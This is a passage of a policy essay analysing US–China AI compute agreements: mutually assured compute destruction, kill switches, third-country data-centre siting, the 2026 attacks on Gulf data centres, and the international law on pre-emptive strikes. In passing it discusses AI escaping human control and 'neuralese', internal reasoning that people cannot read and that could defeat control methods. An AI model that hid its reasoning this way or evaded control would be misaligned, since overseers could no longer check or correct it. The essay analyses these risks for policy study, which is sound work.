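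Monitoring helps mainly with private information. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the blogger Dave Friedman argues that monitoring can help establish whether a state has broken an obligation, but cannot give that state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. MACD is supposed to supply that reason, because a state that broke its promise would lose its data centres, but this works only if its rival would really destroy them.

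### Calling the bluff

Davidson's main objection is that the rival might not carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, the United States does not attack Russia, because Russia would retaliate. By the same logic, he points out in his Forethought essay, the United States would not destroy China's data centres even if China cheated, because China would then destroy America's.

Suppose the United States cheats. China can destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it can leave both sides' data centres standing and race. Davidson doubts that destruction would help China win, because the Americans would already be ahead and could copy their models and algorithms elsewhere before the data centres were destroyed. China would also have a smaller share of the world's remaining compute, since most of the chips in cold storage are American. It would therefore act only if its leaders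 firmly believed that a fast intelligence explosion might end with AI beyond anyone's control. Leaders change and public support can fade, and a few days of hesitation might give the United States all the time it needed.

Businesses would also press governments to hesitate. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the physical economy. American customers would lose working data centres under MACD, whereas export controls restrict sales to foreign customers.

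A country can expect to gain from cheating even if it thinks its rival might punish it. Suppose China would gain $20 trillion from an intelligence explosion if it went unpunished, but lose $10 trillion if it were punished. On average, China would gain from cheating unless the chance of punishment were above two-thirds. If monitors catch nine violations in ten, then to be deterred, China has to believe that Washington is at least 74% likely to act on a violation they detect.

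Kokotajlo replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that the loss is meant to be huge, so that governments accept it only to prevent something worse. He thinks no country should get away with doing something extremely threatening, but that neither Washington nor Beijing should be able to veto any research it dislikes.

Kokotajlo concedes, however, that a government might proceed anyway, betting that others would not carry out the threat. In his example, a new president lets American companies go on to build superintelligence after real progress on safety, and other governments have to hope for the best. He still considers this much better than the present course, partly because the world would have gained several years to study the risks. He also argues that other governments would have acted if they had expected conquest or disaster, so their restraint would mean that the risk was not too high.

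Their restraint would be less reassuring than that. A government that would lose $10 trillion by acting, and that feared a $50 trillion disaster, would tolerate any risk of disaster up to one in five. Kokotajlo's example also involves a violation that nobody disputes, and doubt about the reading would make it easier to justify doing nothing. If the government were only 50% sure that a violation was taking place, it would tolerate a risk of up to two in five of disaster from a real violation.

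The threat may well be tested. According to Friedman, Plan A estimates a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

### Acting too readily

Plan A's critics also fear that the threat could be carried out when it shouldn't be. In the comments on *AI 2040*, the critic who called the plan half a deal suggests that Beijing might refuse to sign because a senile or unstable American president could set off the destruction. The critic also thinks a sensible official would expect governments to use MACD more often for reasons unrelated to AI than to stop an intelligence explosion, because AI has no signal as clear as a missile launch.

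China might also use a weak reading as a pretext for carrying out the threat if its economy depended less on AI. But if the destruction cost China $4 trillion and the United States $10 trillion, China would gain only if its leaders valued each dollar of American loss at more than 40 cents. It is hard to imagine leaders valuing a trading partner's losses that highly, but easier if the two countries were close to war.

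Washington could also be tempted to carry out the threat. Davidson worries that Plan A would let China nearly catch up in compute and fully catch up in algorithms. Destruction would restore America's old lead in compute, but not its lead in algorithms. An American government that regretted the deal might therefore welcome an excuse to end it. If honest data centres failed ten audits a day, the government would always have an unexplained reading to cite.

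A side could have a legitimate reason to use MACD in an unrelated quarrel. If a war over Taiwan ended the inspections, each side would have reason to fear that the other was racing in secret. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that governments might then fire missiles at each other's data centres even without MACD. He sees MACD as a fail-safe that would make the destruction less likely to start a world war.

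Friedman contrasts data centres built to be easy to destroy with nuclear forces that can survive a surprise attack, whose owners have no need to fire first. Friedman calls the data centres economic hostages under "use-it-or-lose-it" pressure, and thinks they could lead to pre-emption, seizure, sabotage or hasty destruction during a false alarm.

The comparison needs adjusting because the data centres are hostages, not weapons. If the United States destroyed China's data centres in Canada, China could still send troops into Mongolia or withhold the codes for American chips. Striking first would give Washington little protection unless it had also secretly disabled those codes or placed troops around its own sites. The pressure to race first may be stronger, because a government that expected to lose its data centres next week would have a reason to start an intelligence explosion this week.

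In Fearon's theory, an advantage to striking first narrows the range of possible bargains. In the territorial dispute, suppose the stronger country would win 85% of the time if it attacked first and 75% if its rival did. It would now insist on at least $75 billion of the territory, and its rival would concede at most $85 billion, so the range would shrink by half. At 90% and 70%, the range would shrink to a single point, $80 billion. If the advantage to striking first were any larger, at least one country would gain by attacking, whatever the bargain.

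Even so, Fearon doubts that such an advantage often causes a war by itself. European governments had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914 and began to worry about striking first only late in the crisis. He thinks the advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle, as it probably would under MACD.

Much also depends on what leaders believe about superintelligence. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to let any country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or block its missiles. A government that accepted this would have less reason to destroy a rival's compute in a panic or to punish a cheat. Karl Mueller, another contributor, replies in effect that leaders might attack because they believed a rival was close to such a capability, even if it was technically impossible.

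If a government had more to lose by destroying its rival's compute, it would be less tempted to do so rashly, but its rival would also be more likely to dismiss the threat as a bluff. Davidson suggests letting AI systems carry out the destruction automatically, which would make the threat harder to dismiss but turn some false alarms into disasters. Better evidence could make a government readier to punish a real cheat and slower to attack an innocent state. A different kind of deal might need less evidence.

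### Limiting compute instead of software

Under Davidson's alternative, which reverses Plan A, the two countries would ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, neither side would have a huge stock of new chips to race with, and building one would take time. A suspicious reading in 2033 would be much less urgent, so the two sides would have more time to bargain and less need to threaten destruction.

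It would also be easier to tell whether a country was building a chip factory than to tell what a million existing chips were computing. But someone would still have to judge whether software was advancing too fast, and monitoring devices can hardly measure that.

Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative and says he would be happy with it, but sees several drawbacks. Governments cannot erase knowledge of an algorithm the way they can destroy chips. New designs may also be more dangerous than larger versions of familiar ones, because they can make the methods that keep AI under control stop working. For example, developers might adopt *neuralese*, in which a model reasons in internal numbers instead of text that people can read.

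Safety may require a lot of compute. If a safe method needed ten times as much as an unsafe one, Kokotajlo expects that a world still building data centres could have enough compute for it within a year or two. A world with a fixed stock of compute would have to work at a tenth of the speed. It would also give up much of the economic growth in Plan A.

Davidson accepts that software is probably the riskier way to improve AI, and adds that new algorithms could leak to secret projects. He would reduce the leaks with better security and favour algorithms that work well only on very large amounts of compute or on specialised chips. He isn't sure which plan is safer overall. He would start with software because governments could later build more data centres but would be very reluctant to tear down existing ones.

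### Destroying an agreed share of the chips

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has proposed a simpler deal. Once AI reached an agreed level of capability, each country would destroy an agreed fraction of its chips. Inspectors can watch a machine crush a chip without needing to know what it had been computing. Nobody would have to re-run a customer's question or explain a faulty log.

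The two sides would still need to know how many chips each had. Greenblatt thinks intelligence agencies could probably estimate a rival's total to within 5%, though errors matter more as the share to be destroyed grows. The two sides might also disagree about whether AI had reached the agreed level, but they could avoid that dispute by choosing a date instead.

The main drawback is the loss of useful machines. Greenblatt thinks his deal is probably worse than a well-run comprehensive one, which would let countries keep using their chips for safety research and ordinary business. Treaties that cut American and Russian nuclear arsenals are an obvious precedent, but even old AI chips can do valuable work, unlike surplus warheads, which do almost nothing for an economy.

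Destroying chips might also gain less time than it seems to. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, destroying 90% of them would make an intelligence explosion take five times as long. But in the group's scenario, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033. Factories working at that pace could replace the lost 90% in about five months.

The deal would therefore have to limit chip production as well, which would make it resemble Davidson's. Otherwise, once those chips were gone, each country could use its remaining chips as it liked. It could even start an intelligence explosion, though more slowly than before, without breaking the agreement.

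## How could a dispute be kept from ending in strikes on another state's territory?

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he wants compute destruction to be "an off-ramp from World War III rather than an on-ramp". At worst, it should leave wrecked chips in Canada and Mongolia but involve no strikes on Chinese or American territory. A dispute over the chips in Canada could still lead to such strikes in several ways.

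### From a reading to an attack

The agreed means of destruction might not work. If Washington withholds the codes and the racks keep running, it has to send troops to a building that Chinese guards may defend, in a country that may refuse the troops entry. If that fails too, Washington can only pressure China through sanctions, which are slow, or by attacking things China owns elsewhere.

China might also move its models and some of its chips before anyone arrives. Staff could carry a model out on drives, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that people can smuggle Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, while Cerebras's much larger ones are harder to steal. The model could then run on chips in China, because Plan A leaves each country with some in cold storage at home, out of its rival's reach. If China restarted those chips,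 the United States could not stop them without striking Chinese territory. China would face the same problem on a larger scale, because after mutual destruction the United States would have ten times China's compute. An attack on American territory might be China's only quick way to slow the United States down.

The suspected site might also lie outside the deal. The AI Futures Project considered a case in which the Chinese Communist Party hides a project beneath a hydroelectric power station. Such a site has no network tap, kill switch or host government, and bombing it might breach the dam.

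But suspecting a hidden site gives a government less reason to hurry than any other suspicion does. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, an intelligence explosion that would take a year on all the compute of 2029 would take about 19 years on the 1.5% that Plan A expects to go undetected. Kokotajlo concludes that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the big, visible projects to get there within months, and should worry about those first. Better algorithms would shorten all of these times, and Plan A would publish the algorithms.

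### Trusting the kill switch

A working kill switch would make troops unnecessary, but both governments would have to trust it. Washington would have to believe that the chips will stop when the codes stop, and Beijing that they won't stop otherwise and that the mechanism isn't also a way to spy. Beijing would want an override in case of accidents, but Washington would fear that override.

Washington could run monthly drills in which it chose 1,000 chips at random and let their codes lapse for an hour. Any chip that kept running would expose a bypass in peacetime, when the two sides could still argue about it calmly. Drills would catch faults and careless cheating, but not a bypass that engineers kept dormant until a crisis. Taking sample chips apart might not reveal that either, so Washington would still want a cruder safeguard in reserve, such as siting the chips in a third country.

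### Troops on the host's soil

Kokotajlo says the United States would "annex" the Chinese data centres in Canada. For Canadians, this would mean a foreign army crossing the border to seize buildings that China might defend or blow up. His interviewer said that if she were Canadian, she might protest quite a lot. President Trump's remarks in 2025 that Canada should become the 51st state would probably make the idea harder for Canadians to accept. Mongolia's constitution forbids foreign troops from entering the country unless parliament has passed a law allowing it.

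Friedman objects that Plan A treats the two countries as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. He expects host governments to bargain over security guarantees, exemptions, access to technology and a share of the profits.

Kokotajlo welcomes the bargaining. He thinks many other countries would be eager to host if Canada refused, because hosting would bring them geopolitical power. Mongolia has no AI industry, he says, and may fear being left out. In return for the sites, it could ask to see inside the data centres or to own some of them. The Gulf states spent years courting American chips and data centres, which gives his view some support. Mongolia's own plans are somewhat different. Inside Mongolia reports that the country has signed a memorandum with the chip company Blaize as part of a strategy called "Sovereign by Design", which aims to build domestic AI infrastructure instead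 of relying entirely on foreign providers.

The owners would also worry about the host's power over them. Brookings points out that a host's laws may let it demand data or change how a site operates, and that the high cost of moving makes it hard for the owner to leave. In Mongolia, China would also have leverage over an American data centre, because Mongolia borders only China and Russia and every spare part would have to cross or fly over one of them. Canada has coasts, so China could supply its own sites there by sea.

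Kokotajlo's answer also has the difficulty that the host state may withdraw its consent. Suppose Mongolia owns a tenth of the American data centres on its soil. If Chinese troops came to destroy them, Mongolia would lose its investment and the influence that came with it. It would have agreed to the destruction years earlier, perhaps under another government, and would have good reason to change its mind when the troops came.

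The host state could shut down the site itself, so that no foreign army had to enter. Canadian police could close the Chinese site, cut its power and stop fuel deliveries to its generators without American forces entering Canada. The agreement could make this the normal method and allow foreign troops in only if the host failed to act within a set number of hours. But the host would then have to judge the disputed reading, and it would hardly be neutral, since Canada is an American ally and Mongolia sells most of its exports to China.

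### The attacks on data centres in 2026

American data centres in third countries have already been attacked. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. According to Brookings, the drones damaged the buildings and interrupted the power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage.

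Banks and payment platforms lost services. A month later another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate military targets, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. In July Iran said it had used cruise missiles against Amazon's main hub in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise* (2026).

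More than six months after the first attack, an Amazon site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some customers' data are permanently lost.

A government could put a data centre out of action for months without an army. MACD requires more than that, however, because damaged sites can be repaired, as Amazon is doing with its own, and surviving chips can run elsewhere. To know that the compute was gone, the attacker would need people inside the data centre to count the broken chips.

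The attacks also weaken the case for third-country siting. They hit two countries that had not started the war, but not the American homeland, which Iran could hardly have reached with drones anyway. They were also unrelated to any dispute over AI. Iranian state media said Iran chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. A large part of two economies would depend on the data centres in Canada and Mongolia, so each would be a tempting target in a war over Taiwan, regardless of the audit results.

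We can learn less from the American response, because the two countries were already at war and Washington might react differently to a peacetime attack on its data centres alone. The commercial response is easier to interpret. Officials had announced OpenAI as the first tenant of a giant new complex in the Emirates, but MSN reports that OpenAI had not signed a lease by September. Companies might be at least as slow to build on a Mongolian site that their government had chosen because China could destroy it, especially since ordinary property insurance excludes war.

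### MAIM's ladder

MAIM has no agreed means of destruction, so its advocates propose an *escalation ladder* to control how states move towards an attack. A state worried about a rival's project would start with espionage, move on to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if those failed. It would announce the ladder in advance, so that a rival whose cooling system mysteriously broke down could recognise the breakdown as a warning and would be less likely to mistake it for the start of a war.

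Neither Washington nor Beijing has published such a ladder. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that a clear American position on theft and sabotage of AI systems would fill a significant gap. It suggests a detailed, mostly classified policy for officials and a shorter, deliberately vaguer one for the public. Some American analysts are already considering the ladder's most extreme steps. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged government agencies to work out what intelligence would justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres. The blogger ludditus quotes the South China Morning Post's report of his remarks in *Quick Luddite Notes*.

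MAIM's originators also advise building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. The Modern War Institute says that 67% of planned new sites in the United States are in rural areas, where energy is cheaper, including a 7.2-gigawatt campus in Montana. But Montana also holds about 150 of America's nuclear missiles. Officers who saw a Chinese missile heading for the state might not know at first whether it was aimed at a data centre or a silo, or whether it carried a nuclear warhead. The advice should therefore be to build data centres far from nuclear forces as well as cities.

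### Would sabotage work, and would it stay limited?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state would lose its project whether it gave the project up or a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja, who summarise this criticism, reply that sabotage can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because that state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If the threats focused on the most dangerous methods, such as research done without people, the state might also choose safer ones.

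Rehman and colleagues also warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, with or without MAIM. Their answer is fair if the alternative is an unregulated race, but less persuasive if governments could instead agree to audits and inspections, which would give them better intelligence.

They also argue that a rival that hardens its data centres and dismisses negotiations would confirm its belligerent intentions. Since March 2026, fortification has been harder to interpret, because any owner now has an ordinary reason to add drone defences or reinforce the roof. A government that treated these measures as preparation for a race would often be wrong.

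Efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme offer some support to both sides. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. No war followed at the time, but Iran replaced the machines and expanded its programme. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to America's continuing efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear development. Within six months those efforts had turned into a wider war, and Iran was firing at data centres in neighbouring countries. China and the United States would have much stronger reasons for restraint, since each could do the other far more harm, but the Iranian case gives little reason to think that pre-emption stays at the lower levels of escalation.

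### What the law allows

The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, though the United States and China could each veto a resolution against itself. A state can also defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence could be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage a proportionate form of self-defence. They expect norms to shift as governments grasp the danger. Existing law does not treat even alarming research as an armed attack.

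Short of force, a state can take *countermeasures*. If China breaks an obligation to the United States, the United States may suspend an obligation of its own to make China comply. Under conditions the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, the response has to be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Before acting, the injured state should normally ask the offender to stop and offer to negotiate, although it can act at once if its rights are in urgent danger. Withholding codes from a few racks fits these conditions well. However, a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If the faulty software update turned out to fully explain the disputed reading, the United States would itself have broken the agreement by withholding the codes.

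| Step | Where it takes place | Legal position if the agreement is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding codes | No one crosses a border | Lawful as a countermeasure if the violation was real |
| Espionage | Usually the rival's networks | No general ban in international law |
| Cyberattack | The rival's data centre | Depends on the damage; wrecking machines may count as force |
| Closure by the host's police | The host's territory | A matter for the host's own law; the owner may seek compensation |
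| Seizure by foreign troops | The host's territory | Unlawful force unless the host consents |
| Missile strike | The rival's homeland | Unlawful unless it is self-defence |

### Could a disputed reading show that an attack was imminent?

Many lawyers accept that a state may defend itself before it is attacked if the attack is imminent. The classic test comes from a raid in 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that such a raid could be justified only by a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

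A failed audit could not justify a strike under Webster's test, because several events that may never happen lie between the reading and an armed attack on the United States. The violation has to be real, it has to lead to superintelligence, and China has to use the superintelligence to attack. If American officials put these chances at 90%, 50% and 20%, the chance of an attack would be 9%. Destroying the data centres might still be justified under the *L*/*D* formula at that probability, because the loss would be so large, but it would not meet the legal test.

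Some governments use a looser test. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed weighing the probability and scale of an attack along with its timing, and asking whether there would be a later chance to stop it. Britain and the United States have since endorsed factors like these. A two-week intelligence explosion might well leave no later chance to stop an attack. But Bethlehem was writing about terrorist groups that had already shown they meant to attack, and a ministry does not show that intent by running unexplained software.

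The nearest precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Israel attacked because it expected Iraq to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Osirak was several steps away from an attack on Israel, much as a training run would be from an attack on America.

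If officials mainly feared that China would lose control of its AI, self-defence would fit even less well, since an accident is not an attack. International law has a separate plea of necessity for grave and imminent dangers, but the International Law Commission's rules do not let a state use it to excuse aggression against another state's territory. No government protested in 1967 when Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker leaking oil off Cornwall, but the wreck lay in international waters and its crew had left.

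### Consent given in advance

The two powers and the hosts could change much of this by treaty. If Canada agreed that American troops could seize a particular building, their entry would not violate Canada's territory. If China had also agreed, it would have more difficulty calling the seizure an attack on itself. This is the best legal argument for third-country siting, but it depends entirely on the host's consent.

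Most agreements leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues considered doing the same with their article on protective action, but decided that spelling it out would make the threat of force clearer and let them limit misuse. They add that any use of force should stop once the danger it responds to has gone.

Cyprus shows how a vague clause can go wrong. At independence in 1960, it signed a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey each take "action" if its constitutional order broke down, solely to restore that order. Lawyers have never agreed on whether "action" included force. In July 1974, supporters of union with Greece overthrew the president, and Turkey invaded five days later, citing the treaty. The coup collapsed within days, but Turkey launched a second offensive in August, took more than a third of the island, and still has troops there.

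Lawyers also disagree about whether a state can consent in advance to force that it later opposes. The UN Charter overrides other treaties, and many lawyers think a government can withdraw its consent at any moment, even if doing so breaks a promise. If they are right, Mongolia could turn Chinese troops away at the border and have the better legal argument.

An AI agreement could leave less room for such disputes by listing each building the rival may close or seize, who may enter it, and when they must leave. It could also forbid attacks anywhere else, including on the chips in cold storage, if inspectors could check that those chips were off. A suspected project beneath a Chinese dam would not be on the list, so the agreement would forbid Washington from attacking it. Washington could instead demand an inspection, impose sanctions or withhold codes elsewhere, and it would have years to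 do so if the AI Futures Project's calculations are even roughly right.
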